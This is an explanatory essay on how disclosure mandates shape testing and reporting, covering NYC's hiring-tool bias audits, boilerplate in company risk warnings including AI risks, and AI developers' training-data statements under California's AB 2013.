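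| | Vendor tests | Vendor does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor must publish any result | 60 | 70 |
| Vendor may stay silent | 60 | 40 |

The mandate leaves the reward for testing unchanged and raises the price of an untested product.

Vendors have a reason to test even if buyers are not suspicious of silence at first. If no vendor tested, products without published results would sell for 70. A vendor that tested could sell for 100 after a good result and for 70 after hiding a bad one, an average of 75 after paying for the test. Vendors would therefore start testing, and the price of products without published results would fall. Testing would start this way whenever the test costs less than 15. If it costs between 15 and 30, vendors test only if buyers already expect them to.

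*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) studies tests that cost nothing. Buyers then assume that every seller has tested, so unraveling leads sellers to reveal their results voluntarily. A mandate can stop this voluntary disclosure because buyers can then believe a seller who claims not to know its product's quality.

### When less testing is a loss

In the example, society loses nothing when the vendor skips the test. The bank buys the product either way, so the test would only change the price and cost 10. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that can raise value from information that, like this test result, cannot. He concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable.

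A test is useful when the bank would act on the result. Suppose installing the software costs the bank 64, so it would lose by installing a product worth 40. Without a test, the bank installs the product for an average gain of 6. With a test, it installs only a good product and gains 36 half the time, which averages 18, or 8 after paying for the test.

A vendor that could charge the bank for the whole gain would run this test even under a mandate, because it would earn 8 by testing and 6 by not testing. Suppose instead that the vendor gets only three quarters of the gain from each sale. Under a mandate it earns 3.5 by testing and 4.5 by not testing, so it does not test. If publication is voluntary, the bank refuses products without published results, and the vendor earns nothing without a test, so it tests. In this case the mandate cuts the total gain from 8 to 6.

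Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model markets of this kind in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Firms in the model usually cannot capture the full benefit of information. If demand falls linearly with price, a firm under a mandate captures exactly half of it. Firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, but buyers then see only the good news. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, but they found no simple condition for telling which.

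Buyers' losses under voluntary disclosure are clearest when testing costs differ. Suppose installation is free again, and testing costs 10 for half the vendors and 40 for the other half. Only the first half test. For every silent vendor hiding a bad result, two others never tested, so silent vendors' products sell for 60. Buyers overpay for the products whose vendors know they are worth 40, and underpay for the untested ones, which are worth 70 on average. A mandate would correct both prices if the first group kept testing, but that group would stop testing under a mandate.

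### What can keep vendors testing

The direct remedy is to require testing as well as publication. Polinsky and Shavell write that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because the disclosure requirement could no longer discourage testing. Actual rules require only some tests. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Similarly, a rule that required loan software vendors to test overall accuracy would not require them to measure errors on young borrowers.

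*Test Design*, a theoretical paper on certification, predicts that simple pass/fail tests will tend to dominate the market when vendors pick the test. It also finds that a regulator could give buyers more information by raising the standard for a pass.

Strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes however careful it was, can also encourage testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers then do not need the test result because the firm will compensate them, but the firm wants it to set a price that covers its liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took the required care pays nothing, so a duty to publish results discourages testing just as it would without any liability. The model assumes that injured buyers receive the compensation they are owed. In practice they have to prove their case, and a test report can be their best evidence, which gives a firm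 a reason not to commission one.

Buyers can give vendors a reason to test by refusing untested products. In the first example, a vendor under a mandate earns 70 from each buyer who accepts an untested product and an average of 60 from every buyer if it tests, so testing is more profitable once more than one buyer in seven refuses. A vendor also often has some idea of how its product would do in a test. Polinsky and Shavell note that buyers should then expect an untested product to be worse than average. If that expectation lowered the price of untested products below 60, vendors would test even under a mandate.

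### Which AI laws require tests

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of duty. From December 2027, Article 9 will require developers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers of other general-purpose models must document their testing and its results for regulators, but the act does not prescribe any particular test.

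California's AB 2013 only requires developers to report on their training data. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois fall between a duty to report and a duty to test. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so they largely choose which tests they have to run.

Employment law shows the same split. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers at Nelson Mullins, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 require employers to give notice of their use of AI and forbid discriminatory uses. Illinois employers therefore have a reason to test their software, but unlike New York City's law, the amendments do not require an audit.

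### New York City's hiring audits

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, which took effect in July 2023. Under DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers and employment agencies may not use such tools in the city without a bias audit and notices to candidates. The duty falls on these deployers, although most lease the software from vendors.

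DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the requirements. Each year an independent auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, "clearly and conspicuously". The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

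If a tool passes 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators and courts treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age or disability. The Baltimore Sun's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that AI tools from Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants.

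*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

The employer decides whether this law applies to it, so the duty to test and publish may not remove the incentive to stay ignorant. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 50 per cent of the weight and an interview 30 per cent is covered, but one that uses the same software and gives the two equal weight can avoid the law.

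### What a missing audit can mean

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers had found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted audits.

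These figures don't show the compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used a tool the law covers. The researchers call this "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for a missing document, which have different legal consequences.

| Explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has concluded that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
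| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses a covered tool meanwhile |
| It has an audit but has not posted it | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since posting must be conspicuous |

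The researchers could not separate these cases by searching websites. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This is lawful avoidance, and may be what some supporters of the law wanted. The 5 per cent figure is also a limited guide to the city as a whole, because the sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers also added some employers that they already knew had posted audits, which would tend to raise the figure.

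There is better evidence that some employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said that clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. The 386 ratios come from just 13 reports, and employers with fair tools may be more willing to accept that the law covers them. The ratios therefore do not prove concealment on their own, but together with the auditors' accounts they make it likely.

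An employer can rationally choose to withhold its results. The law's penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a discrimination case can cost far more, and posting a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The mandate therefore worked much like voluntary disclosure. Because 95 per cent of employers posted no results, job seekers could infer almost nothing about an employer that didn't post.

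### Enforcement since 2025

Only an authority that can investigate companies can tell whether they hid test results or never ran the tests. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least sometimes, through subpoenas and sworn testimony. Local Law 144 had little enforcement of this kind in its first two years. In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the period from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

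AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that, according to the comptroller's review, the department found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. These instances are only potential violations because the scope question applies to them too. Complaints did not make up for the department's limited findings. DCI Consulting, which itself performs bias audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that most of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

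Enforcement now looks more likely. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a city strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws against AI companies. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. The firm advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could show whether an employer without a posted audit has no covered tool, never tested the one it has, or is hiding the result. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

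## How company risk warnings become boilerplate

A company that has to disclose a weakness still chooses how to describe it. Much of the evidence on how companies use this freedom comes from the risk warnings in US annual reports, which investors read to judge what a company's shares are worth. In December 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, began to require most listed companies to describe their most significant risks in Item 1A of the annual report. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) explains that the rule does not name any particular risk. It tells companies to use everyday language and avoid boilerplate that could apply to any of them. But companies already had a reason to write boilerplate, because risk warnings had been protecting them from lawsuits for ten years.

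### A warning as a legal defence

Suppose a software company forecasts that its sales will grow by 10 per cent, but they fall. Its share price drops, and shareholders sue, alleging that the forecast misled them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects the company from this claim if it accompanied the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ. A judge who finds the warnings adequate will typically dismiss the claim early, without asking what the managers knew when they made the forecast, which spares the company the expense of handing over its internal documents.

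The warnings need not mention the particular thing that went wrong. Congress did not define "meaningful", but the report accompanying the act ruled out boilerplate. Nelson and Pritchard also cite courts that denied companies protection when their warnings stayed the same while the risks changed. In principle, the law favours the specific, up-to-date warnings that investors would want.

### Why lawyers add, copy and keep warnings

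Suppose the company's lawyer could warn about an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year. If it happened without a warning, the company would lose an extra $30 million in court. The warning is therefore worth an average of $3,000 a year, more than it costs to write a sentence, so the lawyer adds it and makes the same calculation for the next remote risk. Competitors' lawyers do the same, so the warning does not make the company look worse than its rivals. Its likelihood ratio is also close to 1, because companies print it whether or not they are in danger.

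A vague warning protects a company against more outcomes than a precise one. "Our suppliers may fail to deliver" covers every supplier, while a warning about one chip factory in Taiwan is little help if a different factory burns down.

Copying a competitor's warning is safer than writing a new one, because a court may already have approved the wording. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a working paper on how judges and the SEC assess these warnings, cites a court that ruled for a company because its text was "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had accepted. Accounting firms make copying easier. A director at one of the four largest told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of companies' risk warnings and the SEC's letters about them to help clients draft their own.

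A company that deletes an old warning saves a few lines but will regret it if the event it warned about then happens. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies wrote more when their risk of being sued rose and did not write less when it fell. They expected companies to drop a warning only once it was obviously irrelevant, like one about the year 2000 computer bug in a report from 2001.

### Three ways to measure boilerplate

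Researchers measure features of a warning's text because they cannot observe what the company would have written if its risks had been different. Warnings about AI from two invented lenders show how the main measures work.

- **Generic:** "We use artificial intelligence in our business. Errors in artificial intelligence may harm our reputation and results of operations."
- **Specific:** "In March 2026 Norvane's model for pricing Ohio loans overcharged 312 borrowers by $2 million. Further errors may harm our reputation and results of operations."

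**Standardisation** measures how much of a text uses wording common among competitors. The working paper on judges and the SEC counts a three-word phrase as common if it appears in 10 to 90 per cent of the risk sections in the same industry. A sentence is standardised if at least 10 per cent of its three-word phrases are common, or if it contains at least ten common phrases. The measure is the share of the text's words that are in standardised sentences.

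Suppose the common phrases are "use artificial intelligence", "may harm our" and "harm our reputation". "Results of operations" would probably appear in nearly every risk section, so it would exceed the 90 per cent limit. The first sentence of the generic warning contains five three-word phrases, one of them common, and the second contains ten, two of them common. Both sentences are standardised, so the warning scores 100 per cent. In the specific warning, only the second sentence is standardised, and it has 10 of the 25 words, so the warning scores 40 per cent.

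**Cosine similarity** compares this year's text with last year's. For each word i, let aᵢ be the number of times it appears this year and bᵢ the number of times it appeared last year:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if every word appears in the same proportions in both years, and 0 if the texts have no words in common. If the first lender reprinted its generic warning unchanged, its result is 1. Suppose the second lender wrote last year, "Norvane's model for pricing loans is new. Errors may harm our reputation and results of operations." That text has 16 words, this year's has 25, and 14 appear in both. No word appears twice in either text, so the similarity is 14 ÷ (√25 × √16) = 0.70.

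Nelson and Pritchard use a stricter measure, which they call resemblance. They divide the number of three-word phrases that appear in both years' texts by the number that appear in either. The second lender's resemblance is 9 ÷ 24, or about 0.38, if we count only phrases within a sentence.

**Specificity** is the share of a text made up of details particular to one company. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures it by using software to count names of people, places and organisations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money, then dividing the count by the number of words. The specific warning scores 0.16 because it has four such details ("March 2026", "Norvane", "Ohio" and "$2 million") in 25 words, while the generic warning has none and scores 0. Real risk sections averaged 0.054.

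| Measure | Generic warning | Specific warning | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | 100% | 40% | Empty text in unusual words; true warnings that many companies share |
| Cosine similarity with last year | 1.00 | 0.70 | Small changes of great importance; risks that really are the same |
| Specificity | 0 | 0.16 | Whether the details matter or are true |

Each measure can easily mislead. If the first lender changed "may harm" to "did harm", it would be admitting to real damage, but its cosine similarity with last year's text would still be 26 ÷ 27, or 0.96. The sentence "In January 2026 Norvane opened an office in London" has a specificity of 0.33, twice that of the specific warning, but contains nothing about risk. The figure of 312 borrowers might matter a great deal to an investor, but it does not count towards specificity because it is neither a percentage nor a sum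 of money. If every lender in Ohio used Norvane's faulty model, an honest warning about it would soon look standardised.

The measures also capture different things. In the working paper's sample, the correlation between standardisation and lack of specificity was only 0.22. When Hope and colleagues had accounting students rate 94 risk sections, the ratings agreed fairly well with the software's specificity scores, with a correlation of 0.51. Researchers can apply all three measures to other disclosures, such as AI developers' statements about their training data.

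### What judges and the SEC reward

The legal incentives described above would be weak if judges and officials punished boilerplate as the guidance suggests. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* examined 144 lawsuits between 2006 and 2015 in which a judge ruled on a company's warnings, and compared each company's text with that of its most similar competitor. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for vagueness reduced the probability that the judge found the warnings inadequate by 13.7 per cent. The same move for length reduced it by 7.6 per cent, although this result was weaker after controlling for the topics that the warnings covered. When judges found warnings inadequate, the most common reason was that the company had left out an important risk.

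The SEC, which reviews every listed company's filings at least once every three years, seemed to care more about whether a company's risk warnings resembled its competitors'. Of the 33,725 annual filings studied, 1,607 led to an SEC letter about risk warnings. Companies with more standardised text were less likely to receive one, but the effect was small, about 0.5 per cent between the 25th and 75th percentiles of standardisation. One likely reason is that SEC staff specialise by industry and so notice unusual text. In a sample of 200 letters, the most frequent complaint was lack of specificity, but 57 letters asked the company to add a risk and only 7 asked it to remove one.

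These are correlations, and companies that write long, vague warnings may also write better ones in ways the researchers did not measure. The lawsuits are also a small and unusual sample. Even so, past rulings give a lawyer little reason to follow the official advice to be brief and precise.

Competition gives companies another reason to be vague. Hope and colleagues found that companies with higher research spending, which have more to lose from revealing their plans, wrote less specific warnings.

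### What changed when warnings became compulsory

Between 1996 and 2005, the main reason to publish warnings in annual reports was the legal protection they gave, which was worth most to companies that shareholders were likely to sue. Nelson and Pritchard tracked the warnings from 1996 to 2010 at 181 companies with a high risk of being sued and 112 with a low risk. The median length in the high-risk group grew from 265 words to 6,602. In the low-risk group, it stayed below 600 words until the SEC's rule took effect, then rose sharply but usually remained less than half the high-risk median.

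High-risk and low-risk companies both reused much of their text. Median year-to-year resemblance was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones, compared with about 0.01 for the texts of two different companies. The low-risk figure dropped in 2005, when these companies had to write new warnings, and soon returned to its old level.

Before the 2005 rule, longer warnings from high-risk companies were followed by larger swings in their share prices over the next year, so length gave some information about risk. This was not true of low-risk companies. After the rule, longer warnings were followed by larger swings in both groups, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The mandate seems to have made warnings more informative among low-risk companies, which had little legal reason to write them. It had no clear benefit for high-risk companies,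 whose lawyers had been writing long warnings for years.

### Whether investors learn anything

Several studies, including two that Hope and colleagues summarise, find that the warnings contain information despite the boilerplate. Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted risk-related words in Item 1A and found that companies that used more of them later had more volatile share prices, even after accounting for past volatility. Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences about risk in whole annual reports from 1994 to 2007. When the number rose from one year to the next, volatility and trading volume rose too.

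Volume of text is a crude measure, so Hope and colleagues looked at how specific the risk warnings were. For 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011, they measured how far the company's share price moved, up or down, in the three days around the filing, after adjusting for the overall market. The average move was about 4 per cent. The move was 0.08 percentage points larger when specificity was one standard deviation higher, which is $8 million for a company worth $10 billion. Mentions of sums of money and dates contributed most to the effect.

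Hope and colleagues tested whether companies that write specific warnings are simply those whose shares react strongly to any annual report. They compared each company's 2006 specificity with its share price reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the disclosure duty existed, and found no relationship.

They also looked at 627 sets of forecasts from Morgan Stanley analysts, who give each company an optimistic, a central and a pessimistic value. A wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values should mean that the central forecast is more likely to be wrong. This held for companies with the most specific warnings but not for those with the least specific, which suggests that professional readers can use the details when a company provides them.

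The share price effect appeared only among companies that reported no research spending. AI developers spend heavily on research, so the result may not apply to them.

The warnings may also have become less useful. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, point out that most of the favourable evidence predates the 2008 financial crisis. They found that share prices reacted less to unexpected risk warnings after the crisis than before it. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) showed that US annual reports as a whole grew longer and more redundant, as Jaworski and Sutton (2026) note in *The AI Risk Observatory*. Hope and colleagues found that the number of specific details in Item 1A rose after 2006, but more slowly than the number of words.

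Long, repetitive risk warnings can still contain news in the parts that change. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* finds that when companies updated their risk warnings between annual reports, their share prices did worse than expected around the filing date. Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023) also find that these companies' shares continued to underperform afterwards, so investors had not taken in all of the bad news immediately. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, conclude that changes to the text of company reports contain news that investors are slow to notice. An investor who only compared this year's warnings with last year's might therefore learn more than one who read the whole section once.

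Changing the warnings can also reduce investors' uncertainty. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* found that investors paid less for protection against swings in a company's share price when the company had changed more of its individual warnings. In experiments reported in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, people were more willing to invest when a warning described the causes of a risk in specific terms, because the risk then felt more knowable. A company may therefore gain from being specific, but it has to weigh that gain against the legal protection of vague wording.

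### The SEC's attempt to shorten the warnings

By 2020 the SEC accepted that risk sections had become too long. The National Law Review reports that it cited studies of their growth and blamed part of it on generic risks that could apply to any share offering. In August of that year the SEC (2020) announced that companies would have to:

- add a summary of up to two pages if the risk section was longer than 15 pages;
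- disclose "material" risks, instead of the "most significant" ones;
- group the risks under headings, with generic ones at the end under a heading of their own.

The SEC meant the summary to discourage long sections and the separate heading to make companies reconsider including generic risks. Lawyers doubted that either would work. In *SEC Approves Final Amendments Modernizing Disclosure Requirements of Regulation S-K* (2020), Shearman & Sterling predicted that companies would not cut their warnings just to avoid writing a summary, and noted that many large companies' sections easily exceeded 15 pages.

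The prediction seems to have been right. Mondaq (2023) describes a study by researchers at Deloitte and the USC Marshall School of Business, which found that the changes had largely failed to achieve their purpose at the largest listed companies. We would expect this if the liability explanation is correct. A large company can easily add two pages, and the reform didn't change the legal protection that warnings provide, so omitting a risk was as dangerous as before. Sorting the text may still have helped readers, who can now skip the generic warnings if companies label them honestly.

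### Warnings about AI

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings by over 7,000 US companies. The share that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. In 2024, companies averaged 2.7 different sentences on AI risk.

AI risk warnings are more common among large companies. According to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), the Conference Board and its partners found that nearly three quarters of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, listed AI as a material risk as of August 2025. They did so even though the SEC has no AI-specific disclosure rule. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* cites an Autonomy Institute count that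 found 380 of the 500 companies added or expanded such warnings in 2025.

Counts of particular risks vary more. The Autonomy Institute found that two in five of these companies warned of cyber threats from AI, while Fortune (2025) put the figure at one in five. In Fortune's count, 40 companies mentioned cybersecurity only in general terms, 18 mentioned risks from suppliers and 17 mentioned data breaches.

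Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that 26 per cent of all US companies discussed AI in their 2024 risk section but not in the description of their business. Only 7 per cent did the reverse. Some of the 26 per cent may face real dangers from other people's AI, such as fraud or a cheaper competitor. But defensive drafting would produce the same pattern, because lawyers have reason to warn about AI whether or not the company depends on it. The researchers read the warnings of 50 companies and concluded that many were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

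Jaworski and Sutton measured quality on a larger scale in the United Kingdom, where companies must also describe their principal risks. They used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. The model also rated each passage:

| Rating | Meaning | Share of the 643 reports with an AI risk in 2025 |
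|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Could appear unchanged in any report | About 11% |
| Moderate | Names a risk area, but no mechanism or remedy | 78.5% |
| Substantive | Describes a mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or targets | 10.4% |

Only 4.3 per cent of all 2025 reports contained mainly substantive warnings about AI. Companies have written many more warnings since 2023 without making them more detailed, as the share of reports with a warning that were mainly substantive has stayed near 10 per cent.

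Jaworski and Sutton conclude that pure boilerplate is rare, but they define it narrowly. Their example of a moderate warning is "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations", which a company could print whether its compliance was excellent or terrible. By the likelihood-ratio test, many of the moderate warnings are probably boilerplate too. The ratings are also approximate, because one person labelled the passages used to check the model and the line between moderate and substantive is a matter of judgement.

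Jaworski and Sutton read every passage that the model had marked as describing actual harm and found real incidents in only four of the 9,821 reports. AI has surely caused problems at more than four of these companies, so a bank should not take the lack of an incident in a listed vendor's annual report as a sign that the vendor's AI has caused no problems.

Neither study measured how much companies' AI warnings overlap word for word, so the evidence that the warnings are similar comes from ratings and close reading. The evidence on share prices is also indirect. *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that companies that disclosed more about AI later had faster sales growth and more volatile shares, and that option prices showed investors expected the volatility. But it covered all statements about AI, including boasts about new products. Companies that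 adopt AI may have volatile shares whatever they write, so the result does not show that investors react to the warnings.

Companies have also begun to use AI to write their risk sections. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes research that found the resulting text smoother but less specific to the company. Heavier use of AI was associated with more trading by private investors, but not with clearly less accurate share prices. Esade suggests that professional investors can find the missing detail elsewhere, while private investors are more likely to take the polished text at face value.

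## What AI developers published about their training data

AI developers had no court-approved wording to copy when they wrote their disclosures under AB 2013, California's training data law. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required each developer of a generative AI system to publish a statement on twelve topics, in any format. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each posted one by that date, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

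Suppose the bank now wants a generative assistant to draft letters to borrowers. It worries that copyright holders may object to the model, that the model was trained on personal data, and that the model may serve some customers badly. The legislature meant the statements to help buyers with choices like this one.

### From "a description" to "a high-level summary"

The bill became vaguer as it moved through the legislature in 2024. Shen and colleagues recount that early revisions widened it to cover personal information, dataset statistics and developers' changes to their data. The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without this information, and considered the requirements modest. The California Labor Federation later backed the bill because employers might use AI to judge applicants and staff.

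Opponents objected that the duty was technically difficult, that its key terms were vague and that it would expose trade secrets. The legislature gave way in steps:

- Committee amendments narrowed the definition of AI and replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary".
- The Senate version allowed general ranges for the number of data points and exempted more systems, such as those that operate aircraft.
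- Later Senate amendments confined the law to generative AI.

The last change removed conventional scoring tools, probably including many that had worried the Labor Federation. For the systems that remained, the change to "a high-level summary" mattered most. Both a list of a developer's ten largest sources and the phrase "publicly available data" are high-level summaries. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no official guidance specifies how much detail developers must provide.

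### The statements, topic by topic

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has five short paragraphs. Anthropic's statement is longer and covers the topics in order. Goodwin describes much of it, and Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes several of its answers. The table labels an answer specific if it gives the fact the law requires, and generic if it leaves that fact open or would fit almost any large developer.

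| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Generic: public data, partners, users, trainers | Generic: the web and third parties |
| 2. How the data further the system's purpose | Generic: they help it "understand human language" | Generic |
| 3. Number of data points | Specific: "trillions of tokens" | Generic: "billions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Specific: text, image, audio, audiovisual | Specific: text, image, human preference, safety |
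| 5. Copyright, trademark, patent | Generic: "may be protected by copyright" | Generic: "may include" protected material |
| 6. Bought or licensed | Generic: data from partners, on unstated terms | Generic: "commercial arrangements" |
| 7. Personal information | Generic: "may include" | Generic: "incidentally" present in web data |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Generic: "may include" | Generic: "may include" |
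| 9. Cleaning and processing | Generic: "a variety of techniques" | Generic, with some detail on privacy tools |
| 10. Collection period | Specific: from about 2018, continuing | Not answered: refers readers to system cards |
| 11. Dates of first use | Specific: 2021 | Not answered |
| 12. Synthetic data | Specific: yes | Specific: yes |

OpenAI gives specific answers on five topics and Anthropic on two, although Johnston considers Anthropic's statement the most detailed, as do Shen and colleagues. Most of the statement's extra length is context, such as assurances about how Anthropic handles personal information. Anthropic refers readers to its model and system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, for the data collection period. Johnston found no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7.

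Specific answers aren't always informative. Developers measure text in word fragments called tokens. Any leading model needs trillions of them, so OpenAI's figure does not distinguish the company from its rivals. (Anthropic's "billions" is too low by a factor of thousands.) The use of synthetic data is just as common, so disclosing it does not distinguish a developer either.

Google's statement is also brief. Shen and colleagues quote its admission that some datasets "include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", which is plainer than OpenAI's "may include". But a single statement covers Google's generative services, from advertising and search to YouTube and the Gemini chatbot, so the bank cannot tell which product the admission describes.

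OpenAI's statement seems to have changed little since January. The sentences that Shen and colleagues quoted then still appeared word for word in the August version, even though OpenAI had released new models in between. OpenAI doesn't name any model in the statement, so it can reuse the text for each release.

In a rough test for boilerplate, Johnston gave Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the text of the law and asked it to write a statement for an imaginary developer, assuming standard industry practice and being as vague as possible. The results resembled Anthropic's real statement, and some phrases were nearly identical. If a writer who knows nothing about a developer's data can produce much the same statement, readers can learn almost nothing about the data from it. The test is imperfect because Johnston asked for vagueness and the published statement may have been in Claude's training data.

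### Why vague answers are safer

A developer that names a dataset gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue over it. In its statement, Anthropic admits only that its data "may include" material covered by others' intellectual property rights. As Johnston points out, lawsuits had already revealed that Anthropic downloaded pirated books from collections such as Books3 and LibGen, and the company faces a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data.

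Developers have much less to lose from violating AB 2013. The law does not assign enforcement to an agency or set its own penalty. Shen and colleagues expect any enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows the attorney general to seek up to $2,500 per violation. At the maximum, it would take 600,000 violations to match Anthropic's settlement, though it is unclear how a court would count them.

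Private lawsuits add little pressure on developers to disclose. A novelist could sue under the same law only if she lost money because the developer failed to disclose its use of her book, which is much harder to show than a loss from the copying. Even if she won, she could get only an injunction or restitution. She would do better to sue for copyright infringement, and a precise disclosure would help her case. Shen and colleagues conclude that some developers may rationally break the disclosure law to avoid greater liability under copyright or privacy law. They call the difference between what a law requires and what anyone enforces the "enforcement gap".

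A vague statement protects a developer better than silence, because the developer admits nothing and can still argue that it has complied. Goodwin reports that many other developers had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish and will probably base their own statements on those. *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), an alert from the law firm Weil, offers companies a questionnaire and a template for first drafts. Company risk warnings became standardised in much the same way.

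### xAI's lawsuit

Shortly before AB 2013 took effect, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block it. According to Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI's two main claims are that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. Shen and colleagues report that xAI's lawyers call the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap to the company's methods. xAI also argues that the law does not make clear how consumers would benefit, so the real beneficiaries are competitors.

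In March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined in July, sets out the case for California. It compares the statements to ingredient labels and argues that AB 2013 passes the lenient test US courts apply to laws that compel businesses to state purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products.

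The brief also lists people who could use the information. Parents may want to know whether a developer trained a chatbot on datasets known to contain images of child abuse. Financial advisers may worry that a tool is too opaque for them to meet their duties to clients. Buyers in regulated industries, such as the bank, may want to know whether a product exposes them to liability.

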